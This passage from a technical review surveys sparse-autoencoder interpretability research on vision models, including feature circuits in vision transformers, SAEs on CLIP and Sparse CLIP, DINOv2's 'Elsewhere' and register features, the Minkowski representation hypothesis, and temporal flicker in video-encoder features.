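Gorton describes the work as a very early report that gives examples and does not try to show how common they are. The later two of the five layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton fitted each SAE to a single branch, wrongly expecting features to stay within one. A later experiment on all branches of the curve-detector layer found no feature that lay entirely in the branch Gorton had used. The most concentrated feature had about 80 per cent of its weight there, and many of the most concentrated features were curve detectors. The curve results still hold, but SAEs for single branches miss features that are spread across several. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work with examples of superposition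 across layers.

### Features and circuits in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) contains the largest manual survey of features so far. The researchers fitted TopK SAEs to the residual stream at each layer of three encoders: a vision transformer trained on class labels, CLIP and DINOv2. They annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total.

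To check whether features are easier to understand than neurons, they mixed 640 visualisations of both for each layer and rated them without knowing which was which. A clear visualisation scored 1, a doubtful one 0.5 and an unclear one 0. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings, and both groups rated features well above neurons at every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, because many features there represented things such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

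In the label-trained transformer, early features mostly describe colours and lines, and later ones describe parts and whole objects. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the patch grid instead of being split between patches. A feature several layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals. The transformer also has curve detectors that together cover all angles, and features for particular rows, columns or patches of the image.

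The researchers then used the features to trace how the network reaches a decision. Their residual replacement model is a graph with one node per feature in each layer, and its edges join features in neighbouring layers. The importance of an edge from feature u to a later feature d is estimated as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where m is the network's score for the class in question, relative to its average score over all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u in the dataset. The formula approximates how much m would change, by way of d, if u went back to its usual value. Starting at the last layer, the procedure keeps the k features that matter most for m. In the layer before, it keeps the k features with the greatest total effect on those already chosen, and so on back to the first layer. The result is called a circuit.

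One circuit, for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, has three features per layer. Its features in layers 0 to 5 respond mainly to green. Detectors for round shapes appear at layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature active only for Granny Smiths at layer 9. Another circuit builds a curve detector from colour contrasts, then lines, then simpler curves. Earlier researchers found much the same sequence in InceptionV1, which has a different architecture.

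A circuit is faithful if its features alone reproduce the network's score. The measure is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means that every feature has its median value. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit built from | Label-trained transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
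| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

These scores depend on a correction for the noisy gradients of vision transformers. Without it, feature circuits in the label-trained transformer scored 74.2 per cent. The graph also has a node in each layer for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a circuit can be faithful partly because of content that no feature represents. One published circuit, for a feature that marks the left side of objects, includes such a node.

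Circuits can reveal the shortcuts a model uses to classify images. Freight cars in ImageNet often carry graffiti, and in the circuit for one such photograph, graffiti, container and wheel features fed into a freight-car feature. The researchers tested seven classes with known shortcuts and removed one misleading feature for each. This made the transformer better at telling real members of the class from images that contained only the misleading cue. The average area under the curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that analyses the whole training set of each class reached an area of 0.917.

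The method has two important limitations. It averages each feature over all tokens, which discards where the feature appears in the image, and it skips the attention and feed-forward modules that do the computing. A circuit can show that round-shape features contribute to a round-fruit feature, but not how they contribute.

### Features in CLIP

Fry and Daujotas each extracted interpretable features from CLIP's vision encoder in 2024, using the first SAEs trained on it. Daujotas also used the features to modify the output of an image generator. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of a small CLIP model, with up to 64 atoms per dimension. They identified features for blond hair, land or water backgrounds and words written in the image. Amplifying a "dragon" feature pushed CLIP's predictions strongly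 towards that word.

Their codes were not very sparse: between 300 and 700 features were active on a typical patch token, with more in the centre of the image than at the edges. SAEs for the language model GPT-2 averaged 20 to 50 active features per token. Joseph and colleagues take this as a sign that vision and language models process information differently. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the number of active features also depends on the layer and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

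SAEs trained on CLIP's pooled image vectors find whole-image themes as well as objects. Zaigrajew and colleagues list features for colours, textures, smiles, lights in darkness, groups of three, and Ireland and Germany. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes classifying features by information scope as well as by meaning, and measures scope in several CLIP encoders with a Contextual Dependency Score.

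Common features are much more reproducible across training runs than rare ones. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five SAEs on SigLIP 2 with different seeds. Each dictionary had 4,096 atoms, and atoms paired across dictionaries had an average cosine of only 0.16. But the 512 features with the highest average activation, which accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation, had an average cosine of 0.92. They include "red" and "two women".

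Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that SAEs are reliable as long as one concentrates on the features with high average activation. This excludes many features that people might want to find, because a feature for something that appears in few photographs has low average activation. Their examples of clear but rare features include "yaks" and "Valentine's Day hearts".

### Sparsity and reconstruction

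An SAE for CLIP can reconstruct the encoder's vectors almost perfectly if enough features are active. Zaigrajew and colleagues designed their hierarchical SAE to improve this trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. It reconstructs each vector at several levels of sparsity at once. One version weights every level equally in training, and the other gives more weight to the sparser levels.

The table compares dictionaries of 6,144 atoms on ImageNet images. "Same prediction" is how often a classifier trained on the original vectors gives the same answer for a vector and its reconstruction. The last column counts features that clearly matched a single word from a fixed vocabulary.

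| SAE | Features active | Variance unexplained | Same prediction | Clearly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.001 | 44.7% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 8 |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 35.1% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 29 |
| Hierarchical, equal weights | 25.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 125 |
| Hierarchical, sparser levels favoured | 17.1% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 140 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 10.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 134 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 5.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% | 238 |

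(The TopK rows have more active features than k allows, which suggests that the limit did not apply during this measurement.)

The hierarchical SAE with equal weights is clearly better than the L1 SAEs because it matches the best reconstruction with far fewer active features. Its advantage over TopK is less clear. TopK with k = 256 reconstructs slightly worse than the sparser hierarchical version, but it activates fewer features and preserves predictions equally well.

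Zaigrajew and colleagues report that larger dictionaries improve both reconstruction and sparsity, but sparsity improves only when measured as the share of features that are active. When the sparser hierarchical SAE grows from 6,144 to 12,288 atoms, that share falls from 17.1 to 11.6 per cent, while the average number of active features rises from about 1,050 to 1,430. Anyone interpreting the code of a single image therefore has more features to examine.

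Better reconstruction also did not produce more features with clear names. The TopK SAE with k = 64 had the worst reconstruction and the most clearly named features, but these were still only 4 per cent of its dictionary. The vocabulary contained only single words, so the test misses anything that takes a phrase to describe, and it included near-duplicates such as "blue" and "bleu". Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the test does not allow firm conclusions about how many concepts an SAE has learned.

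### Image atoms and text atoms

CLIP puts images and captions in the same space, so one might expect a dictionary for that space to have a "dog" atom that serves both photographs of dogs and sentences about them. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an encoder from Apple that learned to generate image patches and text. They trained SAEs on 600,000 vectors of images and captions from COCO and gave each feature a modality score,

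score = (average activation on images) / (average activation on images + average activation on captions).

A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, 0 means only captions do, and ½ means both do equally. In all four models, most features scored near 0 or 1. The rest scored in between and contributed very little to the reconstructions.

Part of the explanation is that image vectors and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the space, an effect called the modality gap. Some atoms encode this gap, and sorting vectors by how far they point along such an atom puts nearly every image and caption in the right group. For many other atoms, the same sorting works little better than chance because their directions are almost unrelated to modality, yet their features are active for only images or only captions.

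Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's cut-off. Suppose an SAE sets every score below 0.5 to zero, and a dog feature scores 0.55 on photographs of dogs and 0.45 on captions about dogs. The feature is then active for all the photographs and none of the captions, even though their vectors differ only slightly along that direction.

Features for images and captions can still correspond. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such pairs with a bridge score,

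B_ij = E[zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(caption)] · (dᵢ · dⱼ).

The first factor in the bridge score is large if feature i is active on images whose captions activate feature j. The second is the cosine between their atoms. For example, an image feature for surfboards has high bridge scores with a cluster of features for related descriptions. Matching image and caption features point in similar directions but remain separate entries in the dictionary, so the space is shared in a weaker sense than if each concept had a single atom.

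How separate images and captions look may depend on how their vectors are prepared. Zaigrajew and colleagues subtract the average image vector from images and the average caption vector from captions, which removes much of the gap between them. One of their SAEs, trained only on images, left 2.6 per cent of the variance in captions unexplained, and its counterpart trained only on captions left 1.5 per cent unexplained in images. A dictionary learned from one modality can evidently reconstruct the other. But these SAEs use more than a thousand features at a time for vectors of 768 dimensions, so good reconstruction does not show that a feature means the same thing in both.

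### Training CLIP to be sparse

One can also train an encoder to produce a sparse code directly, instead of fitting an SAE to it afterwards. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with two changes to CLIP. They lengthened the final vector from 768 entries to 55,296 and applied a ReLU so that no entry could be negative. They then trained on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs with CLIP's usual matching objective, without a reconstruction loss or sparsity penalty.

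The ReLU leads to sparsity because of how CLIP compares vectors. The similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths. If no entry is negative, every feature that an image and a caption share raises their similarity, and no negative product can offset it. To make a photograph of a dog less similar to a caption about a bridge, training has to make them active on different features.

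Small trials showed that both changes were necessary. Adding only the ReLU reduced accuracy, while lengthening the vector without it neither improved accuracy nor produced sparsity. An L1 penalty or a TopK limit worked worse than the ReLU alone, perhaps because they made the code sparse too early in training. Qin and colleagues could adjust sparsity by capping the factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities before comparing them. They trained two full-size models with different caps, which the table compares with an ordinary CLIP model of the same type.

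| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| General classification, average of six tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Fine-grained classification, average of six tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

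Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. The first sparse model's average classification scores support this, with only about 365 active entries per image. But both sparse models were worse at retrieval, especially the sparser one. Qin and colleagues suspect that a sparse code concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test often mention several subjects.

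For comparison, they replaced the activations in a smaller CLIP model with an SAE's reconstructions. The SAE came from Prisma, an open-source toolkit by Joseph and others. The general average fell from 57.5 to 56.6, the fine-grained average from 71.1 to 69.5, and ImageNet accuracy from 68.8 to 67.5. The 1.3-point loss on ImageNet is close to Sparse CLIP's 0.9-point loss. Other SAEs lose less or more depending on how sparse they are. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that reconstruction changed between 0.5 and 7 per cent of a classifier's predictions, depending on the SAE's sparsity.

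Sparse CLIP's advantage is clearer in its features, most of which are active for both images and text. This was already true after 1 per cent of training. A "British" feature, for instance, responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and to the names of cities. The training objective explains much of the difference from ordinary SAEs. A feature that is active only for images adds nothing to an image's dot product with any caption, but it lengthens the image vector and so lowers its cosine similarity to every caption. An SAE's reconstruction loss does not penalise features for being active only for images.

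Qin and colleagues also used OpenAI's original CLIP to measure clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559, against 0.519 for the Prisma SAE, 0.521 for Daujotas's SAE and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The measure counts even very weak activations, which probably favours sparser codes. The sparser model had about 344 active features per image in this test, compared with 916 for the Prisma SAE and more than 10,000 for Daujotas's.

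Some features changed their meaning completely during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Qin and colleagues could see these changes only because they trained the model themselves and kept intermediate versions. They acknowledge that their findings from a sparse model do not carry over directly to the CLIP models already in use. The longer output vector also adds 14 per cent to the vision encoder's parameters, and they leave open whether the gains in accuracy come from sparsity or from the extra parameters.

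## What do they find in image encoders trained without text?

DINOv2 learned from images alone, so nothing in its training tied directions in its activations to words or categories. The main study of its features is *Into the Rabbit Hull*, in which Fel and colleagues fitted a large dictionary, identified which features matter for three common uses of the encoder, and then asked whether sparse sums of directions describe DINOv2 well.

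### Ranking 32,000 features

The dictionary is an archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms for 768-dimensional activations, and it uses 8 atoms per token. Fel and colleagues trained it on about 1.4 million ImageNet images with 261 tokens each, for a total of about 365 million tokens. It explains over 88 per cent of the variance.

Nobody can look through 32,000 features one by one, so the researchers ranked them by their usefulness for particular tasks. DINOv2 outputs only vectors. To get class names or distances from it, people usually train a linear head, a weight matrix that turns each activation into the desired outputs. If w is the row of weights for one output, such as the class "rabbit", the head computes w · x. The SAE approximates x as a sum of atoms, so, leaving out constant offsets,

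w · x ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + z_m(w · d_m).

Each term belongs to one feature, and its average over many tokens, z̄ᵢ(w · dᵢ), is the feature's importance for that output. Suppose w has a dot product of 0.5 with an atom for long ears and 0.1 with an atom for grass. If the average coefficients are 0.02 and 0.3, the ears contribute 0.01 and the grass 0.03, so a common feature can outrank a more specific one. For linear heads, several standard ways of measuring importance give this same score. The score omits any contribution to the output from the 12 per cent of variance that the SAE does not reconstruct.

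Fel and colleagues applied this to heads for classification, segmentation (labeling each part of an image by the kind of object it shows) and depth estimation. Classification used the largest share of the dictionary and depth estimation the smallest, probably because a classifier has many more outputs.

The 100 most important atoms for each task also pointed in more similar directions than randomly chosen atoms did. Fel and colleagues suggest that each task uses its own small region of the activation space. But some of this similarity comes from how the atoms were selected, and comparing them with random atoms does not correct for that. For example, two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same head direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of about 0.25 with each other.

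### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

For many ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features is active across much of the picture but not on the animal. The feature becomes inactive if the animal is removed from the picture, so it does not simply detect background. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features.

They tested whether the feature depended on the animal with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect. For each explanation, they ran the encoder and the SAE on 8,000 masked images. They measured the importance of each location as the feature's average activation over the masks that leave it visible. The animal was the most important region, even though the feature is inactive there.

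An ordinary heatmap of an "Elsewhere" feature would therefore be misleading. Researchers often overlay a feature's activations on the image and assume that the feature represents whatever is under the bright areas. If those areas were grass and sky, the heatmap would suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings. But attention in a vision transformer passes information between tokens, so the token for a patch of grass can also encode that there is a rabbit nearby.

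Fel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a learned negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not in this patch. They suggest that spreading the evidence across patches helps when something hides part of the object, since their classifier uses the average of all patch tokens along with the CLS token. The masking test shows only that the feature depends on the object.

Feature absorption could produce the same map without any negation in DINOv2. A general feature for "this picture contains a rabbit" might stay inactive on the rabbit's own patches because more specific features, for ears or fur, already cover that information. In that case, the hole in the map would come from how the SAE splits the activation into features. Comparing dictionaries with different designs might help distinguish the two explanations.

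### Borders and depth

The 50 most important features for segmentation all follow the outlines of objects. Some trace animal ears, and others trace the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. Their atoms are close together in a two-dimensional map of the dictionary.

DINOv2 had no training in three-dimensional vision, but a linear head can estimate depth from its activations. To find out which cues the head relies on, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and measured how the 100 most important depth features changed:

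- a local median blur, to suppress shadows
- a global blur, to remove fine detail
- a high-pass filter, to emphasise geometric patterns
- soft edge enhancement, to retain contours
- warping, to distort perspective

The features formed three main groups according to which changes affected them.

| Family | Changes that affect it | What its images show |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | warping, high-pass filter | converging lines |
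| Shadow | mainly the median blur | soft lighting gradients and cast shadows |
| Local detail | global and median blur | transitions between sharp and smooth areas |

These are among the cues people use to judge depth with one eye. The families overlap, because many features reacted to several kinds of change. A median blur removes texture as well as shadows, so the label "shadow" is based partly on how the example images look.

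People named all these features by studying activation maps and example images, and in some cases by editing or masking images. No language model proposed the names. Human categories still affected which features people examined, because the ranking came from heads trained on human-defined tasks. The named features are a small part of the dictionary, and the others may be harder to name.

### Registers and the CLS token

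Fel and colleagues also examined where in the token sequence each feature occurs. They averaged each feature's activation at each of the 261 positions over 1.4 million images and computed the entropy of the resulting profile. The entropy ranges from zero, for a feature that appears on only one token, to ln 261, or about 5.6, for one that appears equally on all of them. Most features were spread almost evenly, but some appeared only in one part of the image, such as the left or bottom, and others only on special tokens.

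Hundreds of features appeared only on registers. They seem to describe the whole photograph, including lighting, motion blur, artistic style, wide-angle distortion and the rippling light patterns cast by water. Only one feature appeared exclusively on the CLS token. It is active in every image, and Fel and colleagues think it marks the token as CLS. The CLS token can still hold plenty of information about the image through features it shares with other tokens.

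Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, describe register features differently. They trained one SAE on register tokens and another on high-norm outlier patch tokens, taken from layer 8 of small DINOv2 models with and without registers. The register features mostly represented high-level categories, and the outlier features mostly represented background and texture.

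The two accounts of registers may both be right. Fel and colleagues list features that never occur on patches, while a dictionary trained on registers alone also has to represent whatever registers share with patches, such as the kind of object in the picture.

Varma and colleagues' account of outlier tokens is less convincing. They had Gemma 3, a vision-language model, describe the nine patches on which each feature was strongest. Outliers tend to sit on plain background, so their patches would show background regardless of what information the tokens held. Darcet and colleagues' aircraft test suggested instead that outliers store information about the whole image. Varma and colleagues found similar groupings after projecting the activations into CLIP's space, but this does not explain the aircraft result.

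Varma and colleagues also removed features and measured the effect on the encoder's later patch representations. Removing the five most active register features reduced their similarity to the originals by 48 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for outlier features. But removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47 per cent, so the damage hardly depends on what the features mean. They attribute the damage to a general breakdown. Replacing one of the four registers with its average value had almost no effect, while replacing a second abruptly cut the similarity by about half. Part of the damage may also come from the SAE, because the edit replaces each register with an imperfect reconstruction.

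### Categories in the CLS token

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLS tokens from ImageNet photographs at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They then looked for features that group classes in the same way as WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes.

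For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category that contains every class for which the feature is active. The feature's coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that category for which it is active. If a feature is active for three classes and the smallest category containing them has ten, its coverage is 0.3. A feature that is active only for ImageNet's two whale classes has a coverage of 1.

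| | Total | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's own neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active for a single class automatically has a coverage of 1, so features that span several classes are more informative. Layer 36 alone had 90 of these with full coverage, for groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 was trained without these category names, but members of such groups often look alike, so training on images could have been enough to bring them together. Only about one SAE feature in a thousand reaches 0.99.

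Olson and colleagues also tested whether SAE codes help a classifier with unfamiliar kinds of images. They trained two linear classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, one using DINOv2's final CLS vectors and the other using the SAE's codes for those vectors. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | DINOv2 vectors | SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 |
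| Newly collected photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation. The first four rows support this, but the loss on artistic images is larger than all the gains combined. Average accuracy on the four unfamiliar sets fell from 67.6 to 66.7 per cent. Giving the classifier more inputs does not by itself explain the gains, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty performed about the same as the original vectors. The codes improved three of the five results with CLIP but worsened all five with a ResNet, a convolutional classifier trained only on ImageNet.

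### Are sparse directions the right shape?

Fel and colleagues used the dictionary to test the linear representation hypothesis, which requires nearly orthogonal atoms and sparse codes. They report four observations that fit the hypothesis poorly. The first three concern the learned dictionary, so they may partly reflect the SAE. The fourth comes directly from DINOv2's activations.

**Atoms overlap more than random directions would.** Fel and colleagues computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions with close to the minimum possible overlap, in which no two have an absolute cosine above 0.066. Among the same number of random directions, the largest absolute cosine would be around 0.22. The learned dictionary has more strongly aligned pairs than either set, and its atoms are concentrated in fewer dimensions.

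This may result from the SAE's design rather than from DINOv2's features. An archetypal SAE builds its atoms from real activations, so any directions that dominate the activations will also dominate the atoms. That would fit the low stable rank of archetypal atoms in the earlier comparison of SAE designs. Fel and colleagues mention the uneven spread of the activations as a possible cause.

Overlap also matters less if the features involved are rarely active together. Costa and Tolooshams propose measuring the interference between two features as

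I_ij = (dᵢ · dⱼ) E[zᵢzⱼ],

where the second factor is the average product of their coefficients. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.9 do not interfere at all if their features never occur on the same token. In experiments on a small language model and on images of handwritten digits, the amount of overlap between features that occur together depended on the SAE's design. In the DINOv2 dictionary, how often two features occur together had a correlation of only 0.28 with how similar their atoms are. Nor does low overlap guarantee clear features: Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between it and how well a language model could describe a dictionary's features.

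**Some atoms are opposites.** For example, the atoms for vertical and horizontal lines have a cosine close to −1, as do those for white and black shirts. This violates near-orthogonality under the strict definition. It happens because an SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so a property that varies in both directions from a midpoint needs two atoms. If negative coefficients were allowed, one atom could represent the whole axis. Anyone grouping features by cosine should account for these pairs, because the two ends of one property will look as different as possible.

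**Some features are dense.** Only three of the 32,000 features are active across the whole dataset, at fairly low strength. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Separate measurements on DINOv2's activations also suggest that position is not sparse. In the early layers, a linear classifier can recover a token's exact place in the 16-by-16 grid almost perfectly. Its accuracy drops sharply after layer 8, and by the last layers the information about position occupies only about two dimensions, so it resembles a pair of continuous coordinates more than a separate feature for each place.

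**An image's tokens form a connected cloud.** Fel and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the patch tokens of single images and displayed the first three components as red, green and blue. The colours changed smoothly across each object and often shifted at its outline. This pattern remained after they removed every direction that encodes position, so position does not explain it. But the smoothness is also compatible with sparse sums. Neighbouring patches of fur, for example, have much in common, so they could share most of their active features, with coefficients that change gradually.

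### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative that they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It starts from archetypes, which are points in the activation space rather than directions. The archetypes belong to separate groups, perhaps one for animals, one for colours and one for textures. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, and the activation is the sum of these contributions:

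x = Σ_g Σ_j z_gj a_gj, where z_gj ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_gj = 1 for each active group g.

Only a few groups are active at once. A token might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures. The weights in a group always add up to one, so a token can be at most 100 per cent "rabbit", whereas an SAE coefficient can grow without limit. The possible weighted averages within a group fill a convex shape with archetypes at its corners. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, after which the hypothesis is named.

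The idea has a basis in how attention works. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to one. The layer then applies a linear map to each head's average and adds the results. Fel and colleagues prove that the output of one such layer lies in a Minkowski sum of convex shapes.

The proof assumes that the vectors being averaged are fixed. In a real encoder, they come from the image's own tokens, so the resulting shapes differ from image to image. The hypothesis requires one set of archetypes for all images. A transformer also adds each attention output to its residual stream and passes the result through other layers. The proof shows that attention can produce this geometry, but it does not establish that DINOv2's final activations have it.

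Fel and colleagues offer three measurements as preliminary evidence, and they stress that other geometries could produce similar results.

- **Paths between tokens.** A straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path that hops between neighbouring tokens stays close to it. The second half of this is unsurprising, since the path consists of real tokens. The first half does not clearly favour the hypothesis either. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so a straight line between two tokens with the same active groups would stay inside it. The line would leave only if the tokens had different active groups, or if real activations filled only part of the shape.
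- **Reconstruction.** Weighted averages of about ten archetypes per image rebuilt its tokens more accurately than the SAE did. But those archetypes were specific to the image, whereas the SAE used the same dictionary for every image. The result mainly confirms that the tokens of one image vary in few ways.
- **Groups of archetypes.** After clustering, the archetypes formed blocks that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. SAE features showed no such clear grouping.

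Even if the hypothesis is correct, it may not be possible to identify the groups from a single layer's activations. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles, so someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether it came from three groups of two archetypes or two groups of three. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to recover the missing information, but they have not yet tried this.

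### Curved concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design also makes assumptions about the shape of the region of activation space in which a feature can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so if three concepts lie along the same direction at lengths of 1, 2 and 3, no feature can be active for the middle one alone. TopK allows more complicated regions, but it assumes that concepts differ in angle and that they all need the same number of atoms.

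In tests ranging from synthetic data to real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues therefore designed SpaDE, an SAE that recovered some of them. So a concept absent from the 32,000-atom dictionary may still be present in DINOv2, in a form that the SAE cannot isolate.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of this criticism. They model each continuously varying concept, such as colour or temperature, as a manifold, here a curved surface with few dimensions. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

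An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways. In capture, one small group of atoms rebuilds every point on it. In shattering, different atoms cover different parts, with little overlap. For instance, if 24 atoms covered a circle of hues, each might cover 15 degrees, and the dictionary would appear to contain 24 separate colour features. In dilution, many overlapping atoms are active at once, and no small group is enough to rebuild the manifold.

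Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised method can capture a manifold lying in k dimensions if, among other conditions, k atoms span those dimensions and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.2 for k = 3. The DINOv2 dictionary contains nearly opposite atoms, whose absolute cosine is close to 1, so the guarantee does not apply to it, although it may still capture manifolds.

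Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture worked best with about four active atoms. Using fewer shattered the shapes, and using more diluted them. They then trained five SAE designs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as days of the week, years and colours. All the designs needed many more atoms than the concepts had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Some of the features for the concept of years responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

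These studies include no comparable measurement for a vision encoder, so dilution in DINOv2 remains a conjecture. The closest evidence from vision is the circle of curve orientations in InceptionV1 and the two-dimensional layout of position in DINOv2. If other visual properties have similar shapes, that would help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, as in the earlier example of hues. It would also mean that a label for a single feature describes only part of a concept.

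Researchers would then need to identify which features belong together. Comparing atoms is unreliable because features that cover different parts of one manifold can have nearly perpendicular atoms. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to occur together or exclude each other, after allowing for how common each feature is. In Llama, this recovered the groups for temperature and colour without labels, whereas cosine similarity between atoms did not reveal the groups they tested. They regard the method as a workaround because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

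## What do they find in video encoders?

A video encoder produces a D-dimensional vector for each of P patches at each of T time steps in a clip, so its output is a T × P × D tensor. Because the output spans time, a feature for a hand should also stay active for as long as the hand is visible. Otherwise, people can't use it to follow the hand through the clip.

The main study of SAEs on video is *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, by Dokme and Vishwanath. They compared DINOv2, which encodes each frame as a separate image, with VideoMAE, whose attention spans the whole clip. DINOv2 turns a clip into 16 × 256 vectors of 768 dimensions. VideoMAE, whose tokens each cover two frames, produces 8 × 196 vectors, also of 768 dimensions.

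The SAEs have 6,144 atoms and a TopK limit of 64. Dokme and Vishwanath trained them on 10,000 clips from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects, with 174 action labels that are templates such as "Pushing something from left to right". They also ran tests on Kinetics-400, which has 400 kinds of action, more varied scenes and more camera movement. Their standard SAE treats every patch in every frame as a separate example, so it has no information about which patches belong to the same clip.

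### Scene, object and action features

The dictionaries contain features for scene elements, objects and things that correlate with actions. One scene feature in DINOv2 is active on flat surfaces, whether someone is holding, pushing, pouring or dropping something. An action feature is active in clips labelled "Pushing something off the table", mainly on the pushing hand.

DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, so it can't represent the pushing itself. The feature must respond to something visible in a single frame, perhaps a hand close to the edge of a table. In general, the features match action labels only loosely. For 50 top features of the standard SAE, Dokme and Vishwanath counted how many of each feature's eight strongest clips shared the most common label. The average was 1.36, whereas eight clips drawn at random from 174 equally common labels would average about 1.15.

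Dokme and Vishwanath found no gap in monosemanticity between VideoMAE's features and DINOv2's when they measured the similarity of clips with CLIP, although VideoMAE's had at first appeared far more monosemantic.

### Why features flicker

To measure whether features persist, Dokme and Vishwanath used lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's activations and its activations one frame later. A feature that is on for the first 8 of 16 frames and then off scores about 0.8. One that alternates between on and off every frame scores about −0.9.

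DINOv2's own neurons averaged 0.435. The standard SAE's features averaged 0.277, which is 36 per cent lower, and 95 per cent of them scored below 0.3. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, turn off in frame 4 and turn on again in frame 6.

Dokme and Vishwanath blame the TopK rule. The SAE picks the 64 strongest features for each patch independently, so a tiny change between frames can push a feature from 64th place to 65th and set it to zero.

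Some of the drop would probably occur with any sparse code. If a neuron's values follow a normal distribution with an autocorrelation of 0.435, a feature that is active only for the highest 1 per cent of those values would have an autocorrelation of about 0.09. (One per cent is roughly the rate at which 64 of 6,144 features are active.) An L1 SAE also sets small values to zero, but its features do not compete for a fixed number of places. The main comparison does not include an L1 SAE, so it can't separate the effects of competition and sparsity.

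A poor fit may also contribute. The standard SAE explains only 45 per cent of the variance in DINOv2's activations. In *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) trained an L1 SAE of the same size on DINOv2 activations from the same video collection, and it explained about 80 per cent with around 28 active features per token. The two teams may have calculated variance differently, but such a large gap suggests that a better fit is possible.

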